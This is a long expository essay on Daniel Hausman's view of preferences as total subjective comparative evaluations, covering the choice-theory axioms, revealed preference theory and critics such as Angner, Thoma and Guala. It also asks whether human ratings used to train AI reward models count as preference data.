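# Preference as All-Things-Considered Comparative Evaluation

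## The view and the question it raises about human feedback

In the philosophy of economics, one prominent account holds that a preference is a ranking of alternatives by everything the agent takes to matter. This can include enjoyment, cost, loyalty, promises and moral principle, if the agent takes them into account when choosing. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman argued that economists already use this concept, however they describe it, and that they are right to. The account is also relevant to AI, because companies train systems on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. Engineers call the records of these comparisons "preference data", but whether that name is accurate depends on what a preference is.

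Suppose a company pays someone to compare two chatbot answers to a question about drinking wine while taking a common painkiller. Answer A gives the risk plainly, with a rough limit. Answer B gives little beyond advice to ask a pharmacist. The rater finds B evasive and would be annoyed to receive it. But the company's guidelines put caution ahead of helpfulness on medical questions, so the rater marks B as better. Has the rater expressed a preference for B?

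Ordinary usage supports both replies. We can naturally say that the rater preferred A but followed the rules, or that the rater weighed everything, including the rules, and decided in favor of B.

### Four senses of "prefer"

Part of the trouble is that the verb "prefer" has several meanings. Hausman distinguishes four in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the opening chapter of his book. When he says that his dog Itzhak prefers ground beef to dry dog food, he is making an enjoyment comparison, meaning that the dog gets more pleasure from the beef. Margaret Thatcher's preference for one policy over another was a judgement that the policy was better, which Hausman calls a comparative evaluation. Such an evaluation is partial if it ranks the options in only one respect and total if it ranks them in every respect the agent thinks relevant. Thatcher might have objected to state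 health care on ideological grounds but wanted to strengthen the National Health Service for political reasons. To reach a total ranking, she would have had to settle this conflict, which is harder than noticing what one enjoys and leaves more room for mistakes.

When people say that affirmative action involves racial preferences, they mean that members of a minority get a better chance of a job or university place. Nobody has to like them more or think them superior. Hausman calls this favouring. Finally, a preference can be a choice ranking, as when a waiter asks Jill whether she would prefer the soup or the salad and only wants to know which she will take.

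Which answer the rater prefers depends on which of these senses is meant. In an enjoyment comparison the rater prefers A, but in a choice ranking the rater prefers B, since that is the one the rater marks when both answers are on the screen. The guidelines favour cautious answers, and a rater can apply them without having a view about which answer is better. The rater's total evaluation is harder to determine because it depends on what the rater treats as relevant, which nobody can tell from the mark alone.

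### "Total subjective comparative evaluation"

Hausman's full phrase for the economists' concept is "total subjective comparative evaluation", and each word excludes something.

Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, a review of Hausman's book, takes the word *evaluation* to mean that preferences are closer to judgements than to feelings. Hausman (2024), replying to critics in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, gives the word a weaker meaning. He explains that calling preferences evaluations means only that they are rankings that influence choices, and implies nothing about where the rankings come from or how rational they are.

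Preference differs from desire because it is *comparative*. A person can desire two things at once but cannot prefer each to the other. When Hausman's son was three, he thought he might become a philosopher, drive a gravel truck, or "ride horses and shoot animals". He could want all of these, but to have a preference he had to compare them.

*Subjective* means that the ranking belongs to someone. Saying that one policy is simply better than another doesn't attribute a preference to anyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also points out. Hausman adds that agents rank the options as they understand them, even when their beliefs are false, so a diner who mistakes mushrooms for beef ranks the dish as beef.

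*Total* is the most important term in this view, and most of the disputes concern it. A total ranking reflects every consideration the agent finds relevant. Given the agent's beliefs and the constraints on the choice, "nothing competes with preferences in determining choices", as Hausman wrote in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, the chapter that sets out the positive view. He derives this from the axioms of choice theory.

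People tend to use "prefer" differently in everyday speech. Someone who says "I'd prefer to stay in, but I promised to help my sister move" has ranked the options for the evening by several things, such as comfort, tiredness and the sister's company, but has left the promise out of the ranking and treated it as a competing consideration. Hausman calls this everyday notion an *overall* evaluation. In the economists' sense, which he defends, the person who goes to help prefers going. He concedes that most non-economists would say the person prefers to stay in.

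Hausman contrasts a total ranking with a partial one, such as Jill's ranking of options by how much they would benefit her uncle. A total ranking need not be careful, and he allows that it may be ignorant, unstable or partly a matter of whim. This matters for raters because they often work quickly.

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner denies that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations. He also denies that economics needs an explicit definition of preference, though he grants that Hausman has articulated a useful model of the theory.

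### Why economists rank

The idea that a preference can include moral principles would have puzzled many nineteenth-century economists, who saw choice as the pursuit of pleasure. They held that a person preferred one thing to another because it yielded more utility, which they treated as a quantity, like heat. The British economist Francis Edgeworth thought utility could be measured directly and hoped that advances in "physio-psychology" would make this possible. Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*, recounts the history of the hedonimeter, the instrument Edgeworth imagined for this purpose. Irving Fisher, an American contemporary, wanted to infer utility from observed behaviour instead. Neither approach produced a workable measure, and economists gave up the attempt in the 1930s.

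Practical failure was only part of the reason. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, credited the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with showing that conduct could never determine a unique set of utilities. If we know a person's utility for every bundle of goods, we can work out which of any two bundles the person prefers, or whether the two are level. But we can't work out the utilities from the ranking, because any series of numbers that rises with the ranking fits it. Five successive positions could carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. In the first series, the step between the top two positions is the same size as the step between the bottom two, while in the second it is three times as large. Nothing the person chooses among these bundles could show which series is the true one, so only the order of the numbers has meaning, not the size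 of the steps.

This is ordinal utility, in which numbers record only places in a ranking, as finishing positions in a race record who beat whom but not by how many seconds. To "maximise utility" in this sense is to take the highest-ranked option one believes to be available. The theory of markets lost little by the change. Hicks and Allen replaced the extra pleasure from one more unit of a good with the amount of another good that would just compensate for losing that unit, and a ranking is enough to define that amount. But Moscati records in *Measuring Utility* that economists readmitted strength of preference after the Second World War, because several important theories required it.

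The change left open what a preference is, which matters for the question about raters. When economists understood preferences in terms of pleasure, they knew what a preference was about. A ranking alone does not show this, since a glutton and an ascetic could rank the same two dinners in the same order for opposite reasons. Hicks welcomed this and thought it turned the theory of value into a "general logic of choice" that could apply well beyond the market. But it also made preference the basic concept, which then needed its own explanation. Revealed preference theory, one such explanation, identifies a preference with patterns of choice, while Hausman identifies it with a total evaluation.

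### How comparisons train an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard method for using people's comparisons to shape a language model's behaviour. It usually begins with a model that engineers have already trained to answer questions by imitating selected examples. The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Asking for a comparison instead of a score helps because scores are inconsistent, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction. Because people are expensive, engineers use the comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts people's choices and can then stand in for them. They adjust the first model step by step so that its outputs earn higher predicted rewards, without letting it drift far from where it started. They may then collect new comparisons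 and repeat the cycle.

The reward model gives each output a single number. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) has the usual formula, in which r is the reward and the probability that a rater picks output A over output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The rewards look like utilities, but they are not purely ordinal, because the size of the gap affects the predictions. Squaring both rewards would change the predictions, though adding 10 to both would not. The size of the gap is inferred from how often raters disagree with each other or waver in their own choices. If every rater always picked B, the best-fitting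 gap would grow without limit, and the data would determine only the order.

Raters sometimes change their answers within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They picked the same answer again in 73.9% of the cases they had first marked "much better" and in 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. It also covers newer methods that change parts of the procedure, such as direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces the human rater with another model.

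Studies that collect "preferences" ask quite different things of the people comparing responses. Participants in the memory study chose the answer they would prefer to receive. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, annotators ranked two responses by strength of preference, wrote a sentence or two to justify the ranking, and could use a search engine to check facts. The 3,603 annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to rely solely on their own opinion. The paper spells this out because "preference" data (the quotation marks are in the original) are often collected using an external rubric.

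*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives an example of such a rubric. The judge must pick the more harmless response, and decide by helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. The rubric is written as a prompt, so the judge was apparently a model. A human rater given the same instruction would be in the same position as the rater who marked the cautious answer.

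### Preferentism and the dilemma

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. Preferentism is the family of views that treat human preferences as the basic material and proper target of that effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticises the position under that name, divides it into four theses: people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences; rational agents maximise expected utility; a system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can; and a system aligned with many people does the same for their preferences in aggregate.

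The outlook is common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, drawn from the more cited work that builds on four founding papers. It found that 82% of them used preferences as a stand-in for values, and that the typical dataset came from asking raters, or models in place of raters, which of two outputs better met the researchers' own criteria. The rater with the guidelines is therefore a realistic case that a preferentist needs to address.

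Hausman proposed his concept for economics, but a preferentist could borrow it. A total evaluation includes whatever the agent takes to bear on the choice, including rules. The rater knew the guidelines, took them to bear on the choice, and let them outweigh the annoyance. On this reasoning, the rater ranked B above A, and the dataset is correctly called preference data. Anyone who insists that the rater "really" preferred A is using "preferred" to refer to enjoyment or to the everyday overall evaluation, and would need to explain why that narrower sense should apply here.

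But the same reasoning also covers a colleague who marks B because she admires it, and another who thinks the guidelines are foolish and marks B to keep his job. It probably covers a third who picks B on a whim near the end of a shift, since a total ranking need not be a considered one. If all of them prefer B, saying that raters prefer B means little more than that they marked it, and an engineer who trains a system on the marks cannot tell whether B was good, welcome or merely required. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a version of this complaint, that preferences bundle values with other signals "indiscriminately" and that an ordering does not record why anyone has it.

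The preferentist therefore faces a dilemma. If preference excludes normative judgement, much of what raters supply under guidelines is not preference data. If preference includes it, the data may qualify, but perhaps only because the word then covers anything that could lead a person to mark one answer as better.

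## How the axioms of choice theory lead to total evaluations

Hausman concedes that most people use "prefer" more narrowly than he does, so he bases his case on the assumptions economists make when they explain choices by preferences, not on ordinary usage. He works out what a preference would have to be for those assumptions to be even roughly true.

### Five conditions

Economists write preferences with the sign ⪰, for "weak preference". The formula x ⪰ y means that the agent either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Hausman, in *Preference Axioms and Their Implications*, the second chapter of his 2012 book, begins with the two conditions that textbooks treat as standard. X is the set of alternatives:

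- Completeness: for all x and y in X, either x ⪰ y or y ⪰ x, or both.
- Transitivity: for all x, y and z in X, if x ⪰ y and y ⪰ z, then x ⪰ z.

If x ⪰ y and y ⪰ x both hold, the agent is indifferent. If only x ⪰ y holds, the agent strictly prefers x.

Hausman illustrates these conditions in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the opening chapter of the second edition of *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics*. Jill lists the alternatives on lined paper, putting those she prefers on higher rows and those she is indifferent between on the same row. Every alternative gets a row because her preferences are complete, and none has to appear on two because they are transitive. Someone who preferred x to y, y to z and z to x could not draw up such a list, and might also lose money, according to what philosophers call the money pump argument. Starting with z, this person should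 be willing to pay a small fee to swap it for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z, and would end up with z again, having paid three fees.

Hausman finds three more conditions in the way economists use the theory, though textbooks rarely list them as axioms:

- Context independence: an agent's preference between x and y does not change from one context to another, or depend on which other alternatives are on offer.
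- Stability: preferences stay largely the same over the period in which economists are trying to explain or predict choices.
- Choice determination: agents who know what is feasible never choose one alternative while preferring another feasible one, and if they prefer one feasible alternative to all the others, they choose it.

Choice determination links preferences to what people do, yet Hausman notes that the graduate text by Mas-Colell and his co-authors never states it explicitly, and that Varian's states it only informally, as a "basic hypothesis" about consumers.

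Neither Hausman nor most economists think any of the five axioms is universally true. People can't compare everything, their rankings of long lists are sometimes circular, and they often settle for something good enough. But Hausman thinks most of the axioms are reasonable exaggerations in favourable cases. A car buyer who has narrowed the field to a few models may well have a complete and transitive ranking of them, and may keep it until the purchase. He is more critical of context independence, which he calls "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization".

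### What the conditions require of a preference

Hausman claims that a preference must be the kind of thing that *could* satisfy the axioms, which already rules out many candidates. In his view, the axioms do not define preference, because someone who can't rank two careers still has preferences about lunch. But they can help show what preferences are even though real preferences don't satisfy them. Similarly, a timetable on which no train runs late is false of every real railway, but a reader can still learn from it that trains travel between stations.

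Completeness and transitivity show that preferences are comparative, because both conditions concern how alternatives relate to one another. "Mary prefers to go dancing" is short for "Mary prefers going dancing to something else." The two conditions show little else about preferences, since the relation "at least as heavy as" among the stones on a beach is also complete and transitive.

Choice determination separates preferences from weights. If Jill knows that x is feasible and prefers it to everything else that is feasible, she chooses it. So preferences have to motivate. A film critic's list of the year's best films is not a preference ranking in this sense if, given a free evening and a choice of all of them, she would watch the one she ranked ninth.

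Choice determination also makes preferences total. In one of Hausman's examples, Bonnie would have more fun going out with her friends, but she has promised to babysit and stays home. If her preferences ranked evenings only by how much fun they would be, she would prefer going out. She knows that both options are feasible, so in staying home she would be choosing one alternative while preferring another feasible one, which choice determination forbids.

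The same problem arises for any ranking that leaves out something that could change a choice, such as a promise, a grudge or a dislike of spending money. Only beliefs and constraints can stay outside the ranking, because the theory already accounts for them separately in determining which options the agent thinks are available. On this reasoning, Bonnie prefers to stay home, partly because of her promise.

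This argument shows that three things cannot all be true: that Bonnie's preferences leave out the promise, that she stays home because of it, and that preferences determine choices in the way the condition requires. It doesn't show which to give up. Most people would give up the third, choice determination, and say that Bonnie acted against her preference. Lehtinen notes that a theorist could instead treat a commitment as one of the agent's constraints or, in game theory, where each person's outcome depends on what others do, build it into the solution concept. This is the rule for predicting what players will do from their preferences and beliefs. Lehtinen still favours total preferences, but thinks it is difficult to say which treatment is best.

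Another gap in the derivation concerns what "everything" covers. Hausman sometimes says that a total ranking includes everything that influences choices apart from beliefs and constraints, and sometimes that it includes everything the agent finds relevant. His reviewers have read him both ways. The economist Koen Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (2013), understands total evaluations as rankings that include every consideration the agent judges relevant. Lehtinen describes them as including every consideration that affects the agent's evaluations.

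The factors that determine a choice can differ from those the chooser takes to matter. A shopper may reach for the jar at eye level without thinking that its height on the shelf matters, and may be embarrassed to learn that it made the difference. If preferences are to determine choices, the ranking has to reflect shelf height, so a ranking that reflects only what the shopper takes to matter doesn't determine the choice.

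In the first chapter of the 2012 book, Hausman says that total rankings determine choices "unless there is a blunder in execution". But an influence that pushes many shoppers in the same direction is hard to dismiss as a blunder. Decancq reports that Hausman treats the context in such cases as one more influence on preferences, not as a separate cause of choice. This preserves the claim that preferences determine choices, but it means that a preference can reflect things the agent would disown. The axioms lead to a ranking by everything that *moves* the agent. To get a ranking by everything the agent *takes to matter*, we must also assume that people are moved only by what they take to matter, and none of the five conditions includes that assumption.

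### Ice cream and the state of the world

Context independence limits what people can have preferences about. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, whether his stomach is upset, whether he is on a diet, and whether the second scoop is likely to drip on his elegant suit. His ranking therefore changes with the context, which the condition doesn't allow. Hausman concludes that Jack cannot be said to have a preference between one scoop and two. He can have a preference between two complete states of the world, with the dinner, the diet, the suit and everything else specified, that differ only in how many scoops he eats.

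Hausman also cites a more modest requirement from the economist Kenneth Arrow, that the description of an alternative should include "everything that matters to the agent". Taken literally, this requires less than a description of a whole world. If the weather in Lima makes no difference to how Jack feels about ice cream, the description can omit it. But it is hard to list in advance what matters, because almost any fact could matter in some circumstances, so only a complete description is certain to include everything relevant.

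Nobody ranks whole worlds when choosing a dessert, and Hausman says that treating people as if they did is an idealisation, not a discovery about how finely their preferences distinguish alternatives. Economists refine the alternatives only as far as the problem requires. One of his critics, the philosopher Johanna Thoma, gives the example of drinking coffee one morning because she prefers its taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks coffee would make her more nervous. To predict what she will drink, we can distinguish coffee on an ordinary morning from coffee on a morning when staying calm is important. These alternatives are still coarse, and a sore throat could make the prediction wrong, but they may be good enough for the purpose. This kind of refinement needs some limits, because a theorist who could split alternatives at will could make any pattern of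 choices look consistent.

### Why preference is not advantage to oneself

Some economists write as though preferring something means expecting to be better off with it. In a 1977 essay, Amartya Sen listed this as one of the two main senses of "preference" in economics. The other sense, which equates preference with choice, raises separate problems about belief.

Hausman rejects the definition by advantage with an example about the US Senate. Abigail prefers that the Republicans regain their majority, though she is convinced, correctly, that control of the Senate will not affect her own interests. This is not contradictory, so preferring an outcome does not entail believing that it would be better for oneself. Abigail could also, without contradiction, think a Democratic Senate would be better for her and still prefer a Republican one, so believing that an outcome would be better for oneself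 does not entail preferring it. Because neither entails the other, neither can define the other.

As Hausman describes the case, Abigail knows that a Republican majority doesn't affect her interests. A defender of the definition could reply that she must get some satisfaction from one, and so is better off with it. But if we insist that her interests must be affected because she has the preference, then "better off" just means "preferred", and the definition no longer explains what preferences are.

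Decancq agrees with Hausman here and says that very few people fail to distinguish "What do I prefer?" from "What is best for me?" He also cites survey research by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who identified "the happiness of your family" as a major component of individual welfare. That evidence seems weaker than the Senate example, because if a family's happiness is part of a person's own welfare, someone who cares about it might still be pursuing their own advantage. Abigail's case avoids this difficulty by stipulating what she believes about her interests.

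The axioms don't support the definition by advantage, because they put no limits on what people prefer. Someone who consistently sought pain and suffering could satisfy them as easily as someone who consistently looked after their own interests. They don't even rule out the preference of Peter, another of Hausman's characters, for a side serving of mouse droppings over carrots, unless he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy. Economists who want to say that people prefer more goods to fewer have to add that as a further assumption.

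Choice determination counts directly against defining preference as a ranking by advantage to oneself. Such a ranking covers only one respect in which alternatives differ. It can match a person's total ranking only if nothing else ever affects what that person chooses. That is a claim about human motives that could turn out to be false, so a definition of preference should not make it true.

### Angner's objections

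In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner objects to the derivation itself, partly on historical grounds. According to Angner, the economists who built the standard postwar theory treated preference as a primitive, a term that a theory uses without defining it. They explicitly refused to explain where preferences come from or how they relate to a person's inner life. On this approach, economics does not need an account of what a preference really is, because the axioms of choice theory can state how preferences are related without one, much as the axioms of geometry can relate points and lines without specifying what a point is made of.

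This helps explain why Angner can still call Hausman's account "a useful model of the theory". In logic, a model of a set of axioms is something that makes them true, and the same axioms can have many models. If Angner means this, total evaluations are one model of the theory, and Hausman's mistake was to present them as its subject.

The other main objection concerns the mental labour that total evaluation would require. In the 2012 book, Hausman wrote that preferences satisfying the axioms would have to come from an "exhaustive comparative evaluation" that economists do not model. Angner took this to commit economists to the theory that people form preferences by ranking the options in one respect after another and then combining the results. He argued that cognitive science, supported by evolutionary considerations, had fairly conclusively refuted that theory, and that economists' models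 of how preferences change contain nothing like it.

The labour would certainly be considerable. Twenty alternatives make 190 pairs to compare and 1,140 sets of three in which a loop could appear. Combining several partial rankings is harder than it looks even with three alternatives. Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives the example of someone choosing between cars X, Y and Z, which rank as follows:

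| | Comfort | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Z | Y |
| Middle | Y | X | Z |
| Worst | Z | Y | X |

A common shortcut for choosing a car is to compare two at a time and pick the one that wins on more criteria. For example, X might beat Y on comfort and speed, Y might beat Z on comfort and price, and Z might beat X on speed and price. The ranking on each criterion is transitive, but counting wins across criteria produces a loop. The buyer could avoid the loop by deciding how much speed to give up for a given amount of comfort or money and applying the same rates to every pair, but people use the shortcut because it saves them this effort.

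Economists and biologists also apply the theory to animals that do no such thing. Guala cites an experiment in which hermit crabs received electric shocks and were more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. The crabs' behaviour varies systematically with costs and benefits, and for Guala this is enough to say that they have preferences, though it is implausible that they review all the relevant considerations.

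### What Hausman's reply concedes

Hausman answered that Angner had misunderstood the word "total", which contrasts with "partial" and not with "ill-considered". He agreed that forming complete and transitive preferences over everything would take an enormous amount of weighing. But he thinks this shows that nobody has such preferences, so economists don't need a theory of how people form them. He admitted that some of his wording had encouraged Angner's reading.

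This answers the objection about mental labour. If a hasty, uninformed ranking can be total, evidence that people rarely deliberate exhaustively does not count against the claim that their preferences are total.

On the historical objection, Hausman grants that important postwar economists treated preferences as Angner describes. He doesn't accept their authority, because he thinks their own practice required them to treat preferences as subjective states. Lehtinen's review gives some support to this claim about practice. It notes that several game theorists, among them Ariel Rubinstein and Ken Binmore, had argued independently of Hausman that the payoffs in a game should include every consideration that affects the players' preferences. This is good evidence that some economists take preferences to be total, but much weaker evidence that they take them to be *evaluations*, since, as Lehtinen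 also notes, some of these theorists identify preferences with choices.

Hausman also gives up more in this reply than he suggests. If an evaluation is only a ranking that influences choices, as he now holds, then a habit that leads someone to pick one thing over another can be an evaluation, and so can the crab's attachment to its shell. He asks more of preferences in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, where he says that they are open to rational criticism and are "not just gut feelings, even if sometimes they depend on nothing else". In his example, Margaret prefers strawberry ice cream to coffee purely for the taste, but she may change her mind when she reads that strawberry ice cream has caused an outbreak of E. coli.

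The two views are compatible, since a preference that rests on a gut feeling may still change when the facts come in. But Margaret's case shows that people can revise their rankings after reading a newspaper, which does not follow from completeness, transitivity or choice determination. If "evaluation" means something that responds to reasons, the argument that preferences are evaluations has to come from outside the axioms.

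Hausman's reply to the claim that no definition is needed is mostly practical. An explicit account helps economists avoid confusing preference with self-interest or with choice, and remember that their explanations will be trivial unless they say something about how preferences among actions are formed. These are reasonable grounds for having an account of preference, but they don't show that Hausman's is the only correct one. Angner, who thinks the account useful, could accept most of them.

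### A fact about preferences or a requirement of the model

Hausman now describes the claim that preferences are total as a modelling choice that economists are free to make and experiments could not refute. He thinks this choice is sensible for many explanatory and predictive purposes but very poor for understanding how people deliberate.

He says something similar about choice determination, the premise from which he derives totality. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* he suggests regarding it "more as a modeling decision than as a substantive requirement". He explains that once preferences include everything that influences choices apart from beliefs and constraints, only random errors can violate it. So preferences must be total because they determine choices, and they determine choices because economists have decided to count everything else that influences choices as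 part of them.

The argument isn't fallacious if we take the two claims as ones that economists adopt together. But it can't show that someone who uses a narrower concept is mistaken about what preferences are. Lehtinen makes a related complaint that one of Hausman's replies to Sen is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that preferences are total.

The package then has to be judged by how useful it is. Lehtinen thinks Hausman's strongest argument for it comes from game theory. If a player's payoffs leave out something that would affect what the player does, the theorist has not fully described the game and cannot expect to predict its outcome. This is a strong reason to include everything that affects the player's choice in the payoffs. But it is a reason about prediction, and it would be just as strong if the payoffs reflected a mix of habits, feelings and judgements with no single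 state of mind behind them.

In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma agrees that idealisations can be justified for a particular task, but objects that a description of the alternatives can yield stable preferences and fit a person's choices without matching anything in the person's mind. For example, the most accurate model of her mornings might rank finely described combinations of drink, schedule and state of health, when she chose tea simply because she wanted to stay calm. Thoma expects most good psychological explanations to cite partial evaluations and attitudes to particular aspects of the options instead of total evaluations. If she is right, a total ranking may predict what someone does without being a state that the person is in.

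Guala draws a different conclusion from a similar observation. He thinks preferences are dispositions, like fragility, and that a disposition can have different causes on different occasions. In his example, Tony was once ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time he felt a surge of disgust, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the third time he avoided it out of habit. On all three occasions it is correct to say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza, though he thought it over only on the second.

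The cause of such a loop need not be in anyone's mind. Guala shows that a three-person hiring committee, voting on candidates two at a time, can end up with the same loop as the car buyer even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. The voting rule produces the loop, so teaching the members to think harder would not remove it. Hausman has accepted Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in this sense, and now presents his own view, that preferences are subjective states, as an account of human preferences only.

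The derivation therefore shows that if preferences are to determine choices once beliefs and constraints are fixed, they must include everything else that affects those choices. This rules out defining preference as enjoyment or as advantage to oneself. It specifies the role that a person's preferences have to play, but leaves open whether a considered judgement, a feeling or a habit plays that role on a given occasion. Economists who study markets can often ignore the difference, since they mainly want to know what follows from people's choices. Lehtinen worries that it is difficult to tell in advance whether a situation is enough like a typical problem in economics for this concept of preference to suit it.

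## Why a choice alone does not show a preference

Hausman's derivation treats preferences as states that, together with beliefs and constraints, determine what people choose. Many economists would reject that starting point because they hold that a preference is only a pattern in a person's choices, with no further state for Hausman to describe. If they are right, an observer who has recorded enough of someone's choices knows that person's preferences.

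### From Samuelson's shoppers to a claim about what preferences are

The economist Paul Samuelson began this tradition in 1938. By then economists had replaced measurable utility with a ranking, but a ranking in someone's head can't be observed either. Samuelson wanted to account for consumer demand while "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Guala). He started from choices and required only that they be consistent, meaning that someone who selects one batch of goods over a second must not also select the second over the first.

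Suppose a loaf costs £1 and a cheese £2, and a shopper buys six loaves and two cheeses for £10. Two loaves and four cheeses would have cost the same, so the shopper has selected the first basket over the second. The next week cheese goes up to £3. If the shopper now pays £14 for the second basket, when the first would have cost £12, the two choices are inconsistent. If instead bread had gone up to £2 and cheese down to £1, the first basket would have cost £14, and a shopper with £10 could have bought the second without inconsistency because they could not afford the first. An observer can check all this from prices, budgets and purchases, without asking about the shopper's tastes.

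Economists now call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. It implies less about demand than the theory of rankings does, though Samuelson said in 1938 that he could not see why the gap was important. Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap in 1950 with a stronger condition, which also rules out loops that run through several baskets. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a programme meant to remove utility from economics produced tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists use these tools to predict choices they have not yet observed.

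It isn't clear that Samuelson thought preferences were nothing but choices, and Guala cites two historians who doubt it. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson said that in much of his early work he was investigating why it helps to describe behaviour as the solution to a maximising problem. He compared this with the way physicists describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a quantity called action. Nobody thinks the ball is trying to minimise anything, and an economist can likewise describe shoppers as maximising without taking a view on what goes on in their minds. This is a more cautious position than saying that preferences are only choices.

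Beck therefore separates three things that people call revealed preference theory. The first is the research programme that runs from Samuelson to Afriat. The second is the claim about evidence that economists should rely only on data about choices. The third is a claim about what preferences are, namely that to say someone prefers x to y is just to say that she would choose x in certain circumstances where y is available. This third claim covers only economists' technical use of "prefer". An economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and be describing her state of mind.

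The claim about evidence does not establish the claim about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economics with archaeology, where the evidence is old pots and pans but the theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise study only purchases and still regard them as evidence of something else. The word "revealed" even suggests this, since a choice would ordinarily reveal something other than itself. Philosophers who attack revealed preference theory mostly object to the claim about what preferences are.

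### Two diners at the same pizzeria

Guala gives a simple example of a choice that does not show a preference. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent also goes to Bella Napoli, but he prefers it and believes both are open. Someone who watched them walk in would ascribe the same preference to both and would be wrong about Tony.

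Once Tony learns that Vesuvio is open, he will go there, and the observer will have recorded him choosing each restaurant over the other. Tony will seem to have violated Samuelson's condition, although his ranking of the restaurants never changed.

Samuelson could set this problem aside because his theory dealt with consumers who know exactly what is on offer. Outside that setting, it is easy to misjudge people's preferences from their choices. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream, so his choice does not show a preference for wasabi.

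An obvious repair is to count beliefs among the circumstances of the choice, so that Tony chooses Bella Napoli in circumstances that include his belief that Vesuvio is closed. Guala thinks this is sensible science but abandons the original aim, because beliefs are no more observable than preferences. The observer cannot work out the beliefs first, because Tony's walk to Bella Napoli is a sign that he thinks Vesuvio is closed only if we already know that he would rather eat at Vesuvio. We therefore cannot infer either his beliefs or his preferences from what he does without already knowing the other.

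### Outcomes that nobody gets to choose

Hausman adds an argument from game theory, where players have to rank outcomes they are never in a position to choose. Suppose Ann can book a curry house or leave the booking to Ben, who would pick either a sushi bar or a steakhouse. Ann never chooses between sushi and steak. But to decide whether to let Ben book, she has to know how she ranks each of them against curry and which one Ben is likely to pick. If her preferences were only patterns in her choices, she would have no preference between sushi and steak, and a theorist could not write down the game. And if she books the curry house, Ben never reveals which of the two he prefers, although her decision depended on what she expected him to pick.

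The natural reply is that preferences are patterns in hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, so Ann prefers sushi to steak if she would choose sushi given the choice. The theory needs hypothetical choices because actual ones alone give absurd results. Hausman says he has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring toast means having chosen it over the flakes, he has no preference between them. If it means never having chosen the flakes when toast was available, he prefers each to the other.

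Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction about a choice, and that something about the person now has to make the prediction correct. He thinks this must be a disposition to take the toast if the person believed he faced the choice. Because that disposition depends on what the person would believe, it is already a mental preference in Hausman's sense. A defender could accept the disposition and deny that it is mental, but could no longer say that preferences are nothing more than behaviour.

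### Can a choice explain itself?

Economists also cite preferences to explain choices. If a diner's preference for falafel is nothing more than her choosing falafel, then "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. This cannot be a causal explanation, since nothing causes itself.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that the objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. On a unificationist view, we explain a choice by fitting it into a pattern that covers many other choices. The economist Ian Little made a similar suggestion in 1949, in a passage that Thoma (2021) quotes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. He argued that a map of England explains the terrain even though its makers constructed it only by reference to that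 terrain. The comparison has some force, since a walker can use a map to find out what lies beyond the next hill. But the map doesn't explain how the hill formed, and economists often want to know what causes choices too.

Beck considers whether the theory could keep causal explanations by adopting a different account of causation, on which X causes Y if an intervention that changed X alone would also change Y. The standard theory of choice under risk links some preferences to others. For example, anyone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a coin toss that might win coffee to one that might win tea. If preferences are choices, one of these choices has to cause the other.

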